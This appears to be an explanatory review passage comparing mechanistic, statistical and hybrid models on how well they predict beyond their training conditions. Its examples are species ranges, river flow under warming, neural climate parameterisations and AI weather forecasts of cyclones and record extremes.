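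They compared MaxEnt with a mechanistic model of plant growth. In the growth model, leaves take up carbon and roots take up nitrogen at rates that depend on temperature, light, soil moisture and soil nitrogen. The scarcest factor limits growth, so cold may restrict a plant in winter and drought in summer. They calibrated the growth model on the same occurrence records as MaxEnt, so this is a second comparison of a statistical model with a fitted mechanistic one.

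They also tried a version of the growth model that used the Farquhar model, a standard biochemical model of photosynthesis. They fixed the Farquhar parameters at the same values for every species, which left 21 parameters to fit instead of 29.

The next table gives each model's AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random site with the species above a random site without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The sites and species differ between Australia and abroad, so the useful comparisons are between models within each column.

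| Model | Median AUC in Australia | Median AUC abroad |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 0.992 | 0.594 |
| Growth model, standard | 0.969 | 0.732 |
| Growth model, fixed photosynthesis | 0.971 | 0.755 |

MaxEnt described the Australian ranges best but did little better than guessing abroad. In places with an environment similar to Australia's, all three models were about equally likely to predict a recorded occurrence correctly. As the environment became less similar, this probability fell fastest for MaxEnt and slowest for the version with fixed photosynthesis. The pattern was much the same for the European trees, with the models differing little in familiar climates and increasingly in unfamiliar ones.

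Sensitivity is the share of recorded occurrences that a model predicts. Abroad, the standard growth model's sensitivity was on average 0.25 higher than MaxEnt's. With fixed photosynthesis, it was 0.35 higher. The version with fixed photosynthesis, which has fewer free parameters, had higher sensitivity than the standard version for 32 of the 46 species. For *Acacia saligna*, MaxEnt correctly predicted 69 of 322 occurrences abroad, the standard growth model 219 and the version with fixed photosynthesis 262. MaxEnt missed the occurrences in Ethiopia, Mexico, California and the Iberian Peninsula.

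A model can raise its sensitivity just by predicting a wider range. If it predicts that the whole world is suitable, its sensitivity is 1, but its specificity, the share of absences it predicts correctly, is 0. The growth model predicted wider ranges than MaxEnt, but this alone can't raise AUC, and its two versions had a higher AUC abroad than MaxEnt by 0.11 and 0.14 on average. A combined measure of sensitivity and specificity closely followed AUC. MaxEnt predicted too small a range abroad for every species. The growth model usually did too, but by less, so its wider predictions mostly corrected an error.

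### Whether MaxEnt had a fair test

Plant records show where a species grows but not where it is absent, so Higgins and colleagues sampled sites to stand in for absences, half of them from outside Australia. This may have put MaxEnt at a disadvantage. For climates that don't occur in Australia, its training data contained absences but no presences, so a flexible model could learn that those climates are unsuitable. The growth model had the same data, but its equations gave it less freedom to fit that pattern. If this is what happened, the structure did help, but partly by protecting the model from misleading data.

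The team acknowledges that MaxEnt might have done better with a different way of choosing absences or with settings that discourage overfitting. They used its default settings and chose environmental variables to suit the growth model. They also mention a study by Heikkinen and colleagues in which MaxEnt was among the models that performed best in new regions.

Switching to another statistical method may not help much. *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space* (2021) compares 11 methods on 108 tree species in the western United States. The researchers fitted each method to one quarter of a species' range and tested it on the opposite quarter. A substantial share of the models did worse than random, and no method was significantly better than the others at predicting a new region. The models used default settings, so careful tuning might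 still narrow the gap. In the European study, keeping only the strongest statistical models did not change the results.

The success of fixed photosynthesis seems to conflict with the European finding that expert parameters brought little benefit. This may be because some parameters vary much less than others. The basic biochemistry of photosynthesis is similar in many plants, so one set of values may work reasonably well across species and climates. Bud dormancy varies with local adaptation, so a value measured in one population may be wrong for another. Fixing a parameter should help when it is nearly constant across the relevant conditions and do harm when it is not. The two studies differ in many other ways, though, so this is only a plausible explanation.

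### Tests with no consistent winner

Other comparisons have been less favourable to mechanistic models. Higgins and colleagues describe two earlier studies of invasive species that included both kinds of model. Shabani and co-workers tested six models on eight plant species, fitting them to the plants' distribution outside Australia and predicting where the plants grew inside it. No model was consistently best. Magarey and co-workers tested four models on six species that had invaded the United States, but chose not to name a best model because they were unsure about the quality of the data.

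Researchers can get around poor data by simulating a world in which they know every process. The conference talk *Predicting species range dynamics* (2017) describes such a test with a simulated plant community under climate change. All the models that added dispersal or population dynamics predicted ranges considerably better than purely statistical ones, but none was consistently best. One of the improved models was just a statistical model with dispersal added. A difference in dispersal can't explain the European result, because Van der Meersch and colleagues gave every model the same migration step.

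The answer can also depend on what the models are predicting. Fordham, Bertelsmeier and colleagues (2018), in *How complex should models be?*, fitted models to the ranges of 20 British breeding birds around 1970 and compared their forecasts with the ranges around 2010. Hybrid models that joined a statistical climate model to population dynamics tended to predict more accurately which grid squares each species would occupy, but only when the team left out a fixed map of past land use. Adding that map improved the simpler models. The simpler models were as good or better at predicting how much each range would grow or shrink.

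A test on summer flounder shows how much the choice of mechanism can matter. In *Dynamic range models improve the near-term forecast for a marine species*, Fredston, Ovando and colleagues (2026) fitted four population models to survey data from the US east coast from 1972 to 2006, then forecast the fish's range from 2007 to 2016. Temperature affected the production of young fish in the first model, mortality in the second, the movement of adults in the third, and nothing in the fourth. The first two predicted the range better than a statistical model based on temperature. The other two did not, although they also contained explicit equations for survival and movement.

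A forecast that the range would stay as it was in 2006 did nearly as well as the best two models, which clearly beat it only at the warm edge of the range. The flounder had moved north before 2002 but hardly moved during the test decade, even though parts of the region warmed. The population models also calculate each year's population from the previous year's, whereas the statistical model predicts from temperature alone. Some of their advantage may therefore come from using the previous year's population, which a statistical model could also do. Fredston and colleagues also did not tune the statistical model extensively.

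Tests like these are still rare. Uribe-Rivera, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2023), in *The predictive performance of process-explicit range change models remains largely untested*, found that researchers had tested whether adding processes improved predictions for another period in only 9 of 29 types of mechanistic range model. Those tests covered dispersal, demography and imperfect detection of the species, but not physiology, evolution or interactions between species. The review found no comparisons of accuracy loss. Van der Meersch and colleagues have since published one that covers physiology. But theirs is the only one of these studies that calibrated the same equations both from measurements and from occurrences, so the evidence that structure matters more than calibration rests mainly on four groups of European trees.

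## Which river models hold up in a warmer climate?

River gauges measure flow every day, giving hydrologists a more precise record than fossil pollen, which shows only roughly where beech grew thousands of years ago. Hydrologists can therefore compare mechanistic and statistical models on hundreds of catchments under measured warming. They have also tested one piece of structure separately by building conservation of water into a neural network that learns everything else from data.

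### From rain to river in three models

HBV works through each day in a fixed order. Precipitation on a freezing day joins the snowpack. On warmer days the snow melts in proportion to how far the temperature exceeds a threshold, so with a factor of 3 mm per degree, a day 5 °C above the threshold melts 15 mm. Rain and meltwater then reach the soil. If the soil holds $S$ millimetres of water and has room for $S_{\max}$, the share of the new water that passes through to the groundwater is

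$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\max}}\right)^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, a quarter of the water passes through soil that is half full, and 81% passes through soil that is 90% full. The same storm therefore produces more flow after a wet week than after a dry one. Evaporation removes water from the soil, up to a limit called potential evaporation, the amount that would evaporate if water were unlimited. The groundwater stores drain in proportion to their contents, and a final step spreads the outflow over several days. The version that Bohl and colleagues used has 14 parameters.

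An LSTM has no snowpack or soil. It keeps a list of numbers, the cell state $c_t$, and updates it every day:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $g_t$ is new information computed from the day's weather and the previous output. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state the network keeps, how much new information it adds and how much of the state it passes on. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the entries of $h_t$. A cell that keeps nearly all its content through the winter can work much like a snow store, although nobody designed it to. *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2024) cites research in which the cells of LSTMs trained only on river flow correlated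 strongly with independent measures of snowpack and soil moisture.

Modellers usually calibrate HBV on one catchment at a time, but an LSTM does best when trained on many. It receives fixed attributes of each catchment, such as slope, soil and forest cover, so a single network can learn how different landscapes respond. Warm catchments in the training data may help it predict how a cooler one will respond to warming.

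In the hybrid, an LSTM takes the weather and the attributes as input and sets HBV's parameters. Bohl and colleagues ran 16 copies of HBV in parallel to represent differences within a catchment. The LSTM could change two parameters daily, $\beta$ and a factor that scales evaporation, but kept the others constant during each evaluation period. In training, errors in the predicted flow are propagated back through the HBV equations to adjust the LSTM's weights. The daily parameter changes mean the network can partly compensate for faulty equations.

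### Half a century of warming in Central Europe

Bohl and colleagues chose catchments in the Danube, Rhine and Rhône basins where reservoirs have little influence on the flow. They tested two versions of HBV. The first used parameters calibrated on the catchment's own record from 1960 to 1990. For the second, they treated the catchment as if it had no gauge, ran HBV with parameters from each of the ten most similar catchments, and averaged the results. Like the second version, the LSTM and the hybrid did not use the catchment's own flow record.

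The table gives each model's median KGE. Each loss is the median of the changes in individual catchments, so it can differ slightly from the difference between the medians.

| Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years | Loss, 2000–2023 | Loss, five warmest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Hybrid | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
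| HBV, own parameters | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The LSTM started as the most accurate model but lost the most accuracy. Its lead over the hybrid was statistically significant in the cold period but not in the warm one, and in the five warmest years the two were equally accurate. HBV with borrowed parameters lost as little accuracy as the hybrid but remained clearly less accurate than both the hybrid and the LSTM.

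On NSE, however, the hybrid still scored below the LSTM in the warmest years. Bohl and colleagues report medians of 0.79 for the LSTM and 0.71 for the hybrid in the cold period, and 0.74 and 0.68 in the five warmest years. The components of KGE help explain why the two scores disagree. The correlation between the LSTM's predictions and the observed flow hardly changed, so the timing stayed good. But its median error in mean flow went from 1% too low to 5% too low, and the variability of its predictions fell from 92% of the observed variability to 85%. KGE penalizes both errors directly, while NSE penalizes low variability less.

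HBV with its own parameters was about as accurate as the LSTM in the cold period, and it lost about as much accuracy in the warm period. The comparison is a little unfair to HBV because its cold-period score comes from the same river and years used to fit its parameters, so some of its loss would have occurred without any warming. Even so, the two versions of HBV use the same equations, and their losses differ by as much as those of the LSTM and the hybrid. Mechanistic equations don't guarantee a small loss if their parameters are fitted closely to one period.

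Bohl and colleagues ran the hybrid separately on the two periods, so its LSTM could set new values for the "constant" parameters based on the weather of 2000 to 2023. This didn't require the new river flow data, and a modeller could do the same with projected weather. But it means we can't credit the hybrid's small loss to fixed equations alone. HBV with borrowed parameters, calibrated entirely on the cold period, lost just as little, which suggests that resetting the parameters isn't always necessary.

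Bohl and colleagues also describe an attempt to reduce the loss using an idea from invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, a co-author, helped to develop. The modeller calibrates a mechanistic model so that its errors stay similar over time. In some circumstances this makes the model generalize better, but it also makes the model less accurate overall, as happened with the rain-only predictor in the earlier sensor example.

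### Where snow dominates

The hybrid's advantage comes from catchments with less snow. Bohl and colleagues called a catchment snow-dominated if more than 30% of its precipitation fell as snow in the cold period, and they left out catchments with large glaciers.

| Median KGE | Rain, 1960–1990 | Rain, five warmest | Snow, 1960–1990 | Snow, five warmest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
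| Hybrid | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| HBV, own parameters | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The hybrid and both versions of HBV lost much more accuracy in the snowy catchments than elsewhere. The LSTM's median KGE fell by about the same amount in both groups, but its NSE fell twice as much in the snowy catchments, from 0.82 to 0.73. In those catchments, the losses of the LSTM, the hybrid and HBV with borrowed parameters did not differ significantly, and the LSTM was the most accurate of the three in every period.

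This fits poorly with the view that built-in mechanisms help most when those mechanisms matter. HBV has an explicit snowpack and the LSTM doesn't, but HBV's snowpack was too small. Bohl and colleagues compared it with gridded snow estimates for Switzerland and Austria, and found that HBV with borrowed parameters underestimated the water in snow by 22% in the cold period and 37% in the warmest years. The hybrid's shortfall grew from 24% to 33%.

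One likely cause is that gauges miss some of the falling snow. A model that conserves water can't add what the gauge missed, so it predicts too little flow when the snow melts. An LSTM doesn't have to conserve water and can learn to predict more flow than the recorded snowfall could supply. The simple melt equation may also contribute, because a constant measurement shortfall would not explain why the models' snow deficit grew with warming.

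### Floods rarer than any in training

An unusually large flood can also fall outside a model's training range. Hydrologists measure a flood's rarity by its return period. On average, a river reaches or exceeds its five-year flood in one year out of five.

In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022), Frame, Kratzert and colleagues used this measure to test models on 498 catchments in the United States. They trained two LSTMs, one of which conserves water, only on years whose largest flood was no bigger than the five-year flood. They calibrated the Sacramento model, a mechanistic model, on the same years, separately for each catchment. They then tested all three models on years with bigger floods. Both LSTMs predicted the rare floods better than the Sacramento model, which also seemed to get worse faster as the floods became rarer.

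However, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Corrigendum to “Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events”* that the code mistakenly started each year on 10 January instead of 1 October, which put some data in the wrong set. With the years split correctly, both LSTMs still beat the Sacramento model on every measure and at every level of rarity, but all three models now lost accuracy at similar rates.

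In the corrected results, the US National Water Model, a more detailed mechanistic model, was also ahead on floods with return periods above 25 years. But its developers had not left large floods out of its calibration data, so it was not tested in the same way.

### What conserving water costs

The water-conserving LSTM keeps amounts of water in its cells. Each day it distributes the rain $x_t$ among them, moves water between them and lets some out:

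$$m_t = R_t c_{t-1} + i_t x_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot m_t, \qquad c_t = (1-o_t)\odot m_t .$$

The entries of $i_t$ add up to 1, and so does each column of $R_t$, so neither step changes the total. Suppose two cells hold 30 mm and 10 mm, and 20 mm of rain falls. If the network sends three quarters of the rain to the first cell and the rest to the second, and moves nothing between the cells, they hold 45 mm and 15 mm. If it then releases 10% of the first and 40% of the second, 4.5 mm and 6 mm leave, and 49.5 mm remain. To account for evaporation, the network has a "trash cell" whose outflow does not count as river flow. If the second cell is the trash cell, the river receives only 4.5 mm.

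Frame and colleagues had expected this constraint to help with extreme floods. An ordinary LSTM can leave some of the water from a record storm unaccounted for, while the constrained one has to store or release it. In the original results, the constraint made predictions of unfamiliar floods worse. The correction does not include a new estimate of that difference.

In 2020, the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that enforcing mass conservation might hurt because rainfall and flow measurements contain errors and often don't balance. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues tested this explanation in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* by training the same three kinds of model on two rainfall datasets that disagree about how much rain fell. One dataset, Daymet, probably overestimates rainfall in the eastern United States. They used ordinary years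 from the 1990s for the test and did not hold out large floods.

| Median or pooled score | LSTM | Water-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSE, Daymet rainfall | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NSE, NLDAS rainfall | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information, Daymet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information, NLDAS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing conservation lowers skill somewhat but explains only a small part of the LSTM's lead over the Sacramento model. The NSE figures fit this conclusion well, since adding the constraint lowers NSE by at most 0.01 and the Sacramento model is 0.07 or 0.12 behind. But the constraint accounts for roughly 40% of the LSTM's lead in mutual information, which measures how much the simulated flow reveals about the observed flow, so whether its share of the lead is small depends on the score used.

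The direction of the measurement error probably matters too. The constrained network can discard surplus water through its trash cell, so it can correct for a dataset with too much rain, but it can't add water when rain is missing. The constraint should therefore hurt predictions more in places such as the snowy Alpine catchments, where gauges record too little precipitation.

In their 2022 study, Frame and colleagues also argued against constraints in general. A constraint can only reduce the number of functions a network can represent, so it is useful only if it helps training find a better one. By this argument, a constraint could still be useful, because two functions can fit the historical record equally well and make different predictions for a hotter climate. A correct constraint might rule out the wrong function, but a test on familiar conditions would show no benefit.

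### A ceiling on predicted floods

The equations of the LSTM impose a limit that has nothing to do with rivers. Every entry of $h_t$ lies between −1 and 1, because $o_t$ is between 0 and 1 and tanh is between −1 and 1. If the network predicts flow as $b + \sum_j w_j h_{t,j}$, then

$$\hat Q_t < b + \sum_j |w_j| .$$

However hard it rains, the prediction stays below this ceiling, and the same ceiling applies to every catchment the network covers.

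Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, measured the effect on 531 US catchments, again training only on years without large floods. Their LSTM had a ceiling of 83.9 mm a day and never predicted more than 78.9 mm. A few observed floods exceeded 200 mm. The LSTM did particularly badly on floods rarer than the 100-year flood in the Pacific Northwest, where seven of the ten catchments with the largest errors had floods above the ceiling.

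HBV and the hybrid have no such ceiling, because their stores can hold any amount of water. They produced higher peaks, but typical errors for the rarest floods were still close to 60% for all the models, including HBV. For floods above the 25-year level, the errors of the LSTM and the hybrid differed by less than the variation caused by starting the training from different random weights. Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV calibrated on each catchment.

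The hybrid underestimated extreme floods for different reasons. HBV passes all water through stores that drain gradually, so it has no fast route for runoff from a violent storm over dry ground. The LSTM had lower errors in many of the arid catchments of the central United States. During intense storms, the hybrid's network pushed $\beta$ to the limit of its permitted range and could not adjust it further. In two Oregon floods, the river carried more water than the rainfall data had supplied to the model, so either the data missed some rain or the model melted too little snow.

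Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out that leaving large floods out of training lowered the maximum flow the LSTM could predict, a limit that would matter less in a model trained on all the data. *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) tested extrapolation without relying on past floods, by feeding artificial storms of increasing intensity to an LSTM trained on 196 Swiss catchments. Bohl and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that LSTMs underestimate the most severe floods compared with hybrids.

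Bohl and colleagues found a milder version of this under observed warming. On the 1% of days with the highest flow, the LSTM's median underestimate grew from 8% in the cold period to 13% in the five warmest years, while the hybrid's changed from 12% to 11%. The LSTM therefore underestimated flow less than the hybrid on the familiar floods of the cold period, but more in the warmest years.

### Adding four degrees to the record

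Modellers can test a river model under more warming than the record contains by raising every temperature in the historical weather data and running the model again. No gauge readings exist for this warmer climate, so modellers have to judge whether the result is physically plausible.

Wi and Steinschneider tested river models on 212 catchments around the Great Lakes by adding 4 °C and leaving precipitation unchanged. They compared three mechanistic models, including HBV, with an ordinary LSTM and two water-conserving LSTMs. They calculated potential evaporation in two ways. One uses temperature and is known to exaggerate the effect of warming. The other also accounts for the energy available from sunlight and gives a smaller increase. A model that has learned how evaporation works should predict a smaller loss of river flow when given the smaller increase.

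In the mechanistic models, median flow fell by 17% to 25% with the temperature-based calculation but by only 6% to 9% with the energy-based one. The ordinary LSTM predicted a 20% fall even with the energy-based calculation.

Wi and Steinschneider explain this by a correlation in the historical data. Warm seasons are also sunny seasons, and sunlight provides much of the energy for evaporation. A network can therefore predict historical flow well by treating temperature as the cause of the water loss. Adding 4 °C without adding sunlight breaks the correlation, and the network predicts too much evaporation. The LSTMs had predicted historical flow much better than the mechanistic models, so their historical scores did not reveal the error.

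The basic water-conserving LSTM responded in much the same way to both calculations, so conserving water did not solve the problem. A conservation law only requires that all the water be accounted for. If 1,000 mm of rain falls, 400 mm of evaporation and 600 mm of flow satisfy the law just as well as 600 mm of evaporation and 400 mm of flow. Wi and Steinschneider then built a version that also tied evaporation to potential evaporation, a causal link that the data had left unclear. With that link, the model distinguished between the two calculations much as the mechanistic models did.

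Mechanistic equations did not protect against a bad input, however. With the temperature-based calculation, HBV and the other mechanistic models predicted falls in river flow about as large as the LSTM's. The calculation exaggerated the demand for water, and their equations correctly translated that demand into lower flow.

The experiment also assumes much of what it tests, because its standard for judging the LSTM is the same physical understanding that went into the mechanistic models. The observed warming in Central Europe provides a partial check. Between the cold and warm periods, the measured mean flow fell by 4.6%. HBV with borrowed parameters simulated a fall of 5.0%, the hybrid 7.6% and the LSTM 8.5%. In the five warmest years, the measured fall was 9.4%, compared with 7.4% for HBV, 10.1% for the hybrid and 12.6% for the LSTM. The LSTM exaggerated the decline, as the imposed-warming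 experiment suggested it would, but by a few percentage points. Rainfall and sunshine may also have changed between those periods, so the record doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

### One catchment or many

The number of catchments a model learns from affects these rankings as much as its equations do. In Central Europe, HBV was far behind the LSTM when neither model had flow records from the river being predicted. HBV was about level on KGE when it was given those records and the LSTM was not. The LSTM would probably have done better if it had also been trained on the river's own record, so the comparison doesn't show that HBV equals an LSTM where good records exist.

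An LSTM trained on a narrow set of catchments can get the response to warming badly wrong. Wi and Steinschneider (2022) trained one on 15 catchments in California. When they raised the temperature without adding rain, it often predicted more river flow, although warming should increase evaporation. A network trained on 531 catchments across the United States made this mistake less often. But in the Great Lakes experiment, the national network still predicted a 25% fall in flow, which Wi and Steinschneider consider unrealistically large. Its inputs did not include potential evaporation, so it could not directly learn how potential evaporation affects flow.

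In a 2021 study by Bai and co-workers, cited by Bohl and colleagues, LSTMs also lost more accuracy than mechanistic models when test conditions were wetter or drier than the calibration period. A network trained on many different catchments might lose less, because it can learn from differences between places as well as changes over time.

The evidence on whether training on more catchments helps is mixed. Bohl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Reichert and co-workers in which adding catchments did not make an LSTM's response to climate more realistic. Even the direction of the response could depend on the training set and the network's settings. They also cite work by Feng and co-workers in which hybrids predicted better than LSTMs when the training data left out an entire region. Bohl and colleagues suggest adding catchments from warmer climates to the training data and repeating their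 test on observed warming. This would show whether a network can use data from rivers that are already warm to predict how a cooler river will change.

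## Can the choice of variables protect a model? Evidence from weather and climate

Wi and Steinschneider corrected their river model's exaggerated evaporation by building in a physical link. Sometimes a lighter form of built-in structure is enough, in which the modeller changes only the input variables. The modeller transforms them so that their distribution, or their relation to the outcome, hardly changes with the climate, and the model learns everything else from data.

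### Relative humidity instead of grams of water

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into columns about 100 km wide. Storm clouds are much smaller, so the model needs a rule for how much they heat and moisten each column. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to supply that rule. They took the correct answers from detailed simulations that calculate individual storms, run in three climates: a reference climate, one with a surface 4 °C colder and one with a surface 4 °C warmer. In the main test, they trained networks in the coldest climate and tested them in the warmest.

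The first input they replaced was specific humidity, $q$, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Near sea level, saturated air holds about 15 g of vapour per kilogram at 20 °C and 24 g at 28 °C, so a warm climate contains values of $q$ that never occur in a cold one. Relative humidity divides $q$ by its value at saturation:

$$\mathrm{RH} = \frac{q}{q_{\rm sat}(T,p)} .$$

Air that is 80% saturated has a relative humidity of 0.8 at both temperatures, although it holds 12 g of vapour at one and 19 g at the other. Vapour condenses when air reaches saturation, so cloud formation's relation to relative humidity should also change less than its relation to $q$.

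They replaced temperature with buoyancy, a measure of how much lighter a parcel of air rising from near the surface would be than the air around it. Warming affects both the parcel and its surroundings, so the difference between them changes less than either temperature. The third input was latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries up from the surface. They rescaled it by how far the air near the surface is from saturation, and the result depends mostly on the wind.

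The table gives the networks' mean squared errors, in W² m⁻⁴. The "ocean planet" is a simulated Earth without continents.

| Trained on | Tested on | Raw inputs | Replaced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean planet | Same climate | 172 | 169 |
| Cold ocean planet | 8 °C warmer | 2,167 | 422 |
| Cold Earth with continents | Same climate | 116 | 114 |
| Cold Earth with continents | 8 °C warmer | 709 | 292 |
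| Cold ocean planet | Cold Earth with continents | 1,098 | 297 |
| Cold Earth with continents | Cold ocean planet | 247 | 312 |

In the training climate, the two kinds of network were about equally accurate, so an ordinary test would have given no reason to prefer either. On the warm ocean planet, the network with raw inputs had five times the error of the network with replaced inputs, and nearly three times the error of a linear regression on the same raw inputs. The error with replaced inputs also grew, from 169 to 422, but mostly because the warm climate is harder to predict. Even a network with raw inputs that was trained on the warm ocean planet had an error of 362.

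Replacing humidity brought most of the improvement. Early tests suggested that replacing temperature alone made generalization worse, and the benefit appeared only when the team replaced humidity as well. The replacements also made predictions worse when a network trained on an Earth with continents was tested on the ocean planet. This may be partly because the rescaled heat flux works less well over land, where evaporation doesn't follow the same law as over water.

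More general remedies were less effective against warming. Beucler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a similar network obeyed conservation laws almost exactly but still made large errors in a warmer climate. Conserving water similarly failed to correct the river networks. Beucler and colleagues also tried dropout and batch normalization, two standard techniques that can reduce overfitting. These lowered the raw network's error from 1,098 to 258 when it was moved from an ocean planet to one with continents, but raised its error under warming from 2,167 to 3,225.

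All these scores come from simulations and measure one prediction at a time. A network running inside a climate model would receive inputs altered by its own earlier errors, so a low score here doesn't guarantee a realistic climate.

Training on several climates can also protect a network. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) describes a network that failed in climates much warmer than the one it was trained on, but could handle intermediate climates after training on both a reference climate and one with seas 4 °C warmer. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that a learned climate model trained on simulations with one, two and four times the present carbon dioxide reproduced the extreme rainfall of a simulation with three times the present level. In both cases the test climate lay between the training climates, and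 the warm training data had to come from mechanistic models. Well-chosen variables can add to the benefit of broad data. When Beucler and colleagues trained networks on both the cold and the warm climate, those with replaced inputs were more accurate in about 95% of comparisons.

### Removing the strongest storms from the record

Most learned weather models take ordinary temperatures, winds and pressures as inputs. They train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one such model, FourCastNet, could predict storms stronger than any it had trained on.

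They removed a quarter of the 1979 to 2015 training data, taking out every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, roughly a cyclone of Category 3 or above. For comparison, they trained one version on the full data and another on data missing an equal number of moments without strong cyclones. For two more versions, they removed strong cyclones from only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random weights, making 25 models, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

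All the versions predicted ordinary weather about equally well. The models trained on strong cyclones predicted the 20 storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. When training included no strong cyclones, the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, while the real pressure fell below 970. If the forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any in training, the model predicted that it would weaken, which is dangerous because nothing in the forecast shows that it is wrong.

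The reduced data still contained storms outside the tropics with very low pressures, but these didn't help, probably because they get their energy differently and have a different relation between pressure and wind. Strong tropical cyclones in other oceans did help. The version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still predicted intensification there, and for 3 of the 13 storms it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. The training data needed to contain storms that worked the same way, but they could come from another ocean.

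Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing storms were the main cause of the failure. In a real cyclone, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances the forces associated with rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre, but about equally with and without strong cyclones in training, so Sun and colleagues think enforcing the balance might not have helped.

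Newer models have improved on real cyclones, although nobody has removed the strong storms from their training data in the same way. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares recent learned models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a set of forecasts that together show the range of likely outcomes. Google's FGN model gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the ensemble in about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, but it still tended to underestimate peak winds. The reanalysis used for most of its training also underestimates cyclone winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a system trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as global weather data forecast intensity better than specialized regional models. This suggests that better data can correct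 at least part of the error.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used a less controlled test with many more events. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond everything observed at that location in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each location and time separately. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

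The learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES was more accurate on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The learned models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the forecasts have a soft limit near the most extreme training value, somewhat like the LSTM's ceiling on floods.

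Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. Training to minimize squared error makes a model predict the average of the likely outcomes, while HRES follows one possible course of the weather. Suppose HRES predicts 40 °C, and on days with that prediction the true temperature is equally often 36, 38 or 40 °C. A forecast of 38 °C has the lowest mean squared error, 2.7 against 6.7 for HRES. But if the old record is 39 °C and we count only record-breaking days, HRES is exactly right and the 38 °C forecast is 2 °C too low.

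To address the problem of selecting days by their outcome, Zhang and colleagues also selected events by the forecasts, and compared how well the models detected records after shifting the forecasts up or down. HRES stayed ahead in both tests, so the difference in what the models were predicting may not explain the whole gap.

They also expected learned models that predict probabilities to have similar trouble with records. Wessel and colleagues compared two such models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 (the operational name for FGN), with ECMWF's ensemble on heat in 2022. They also included a statistically corrected version of the ensemble, because weather services usually correct raw forecasts before using them. The first row of the table uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

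| Record-breaking heat over land | Physics ensemble | Physics ensemble, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The learned models did best, but the corrected ensemble missed about as few records, so many of the raw ensemble's misses came from errors that a simple statistical adjustment could remove. The ranking also depended on the reference data. The learned models kept a smaller lead in three-day forecasts, at 7% and 10%, when compared against weather stations, and the results were mixed against the older reanalysis used in most such studies.

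These results change what to expect for heat in practice, but they don't contradict the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the July record in London may be common in southern Spain, so a model can have trained on similar heat elsewhere. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, removed strong cyclones across the entire tropics from the training data. Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year and say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

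### A physical core with learned clouds

*Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) describes NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google that builds in much more structure than a change of variables does. A conventional solver moves air, heat and moisture around the globe according to the equations of fluid motion. A neural network then estimates the effects of clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes in each column of air, and the solver uses those estimates in its next step. Training adjusts the network over many such steps, so it learns to work with the solver.

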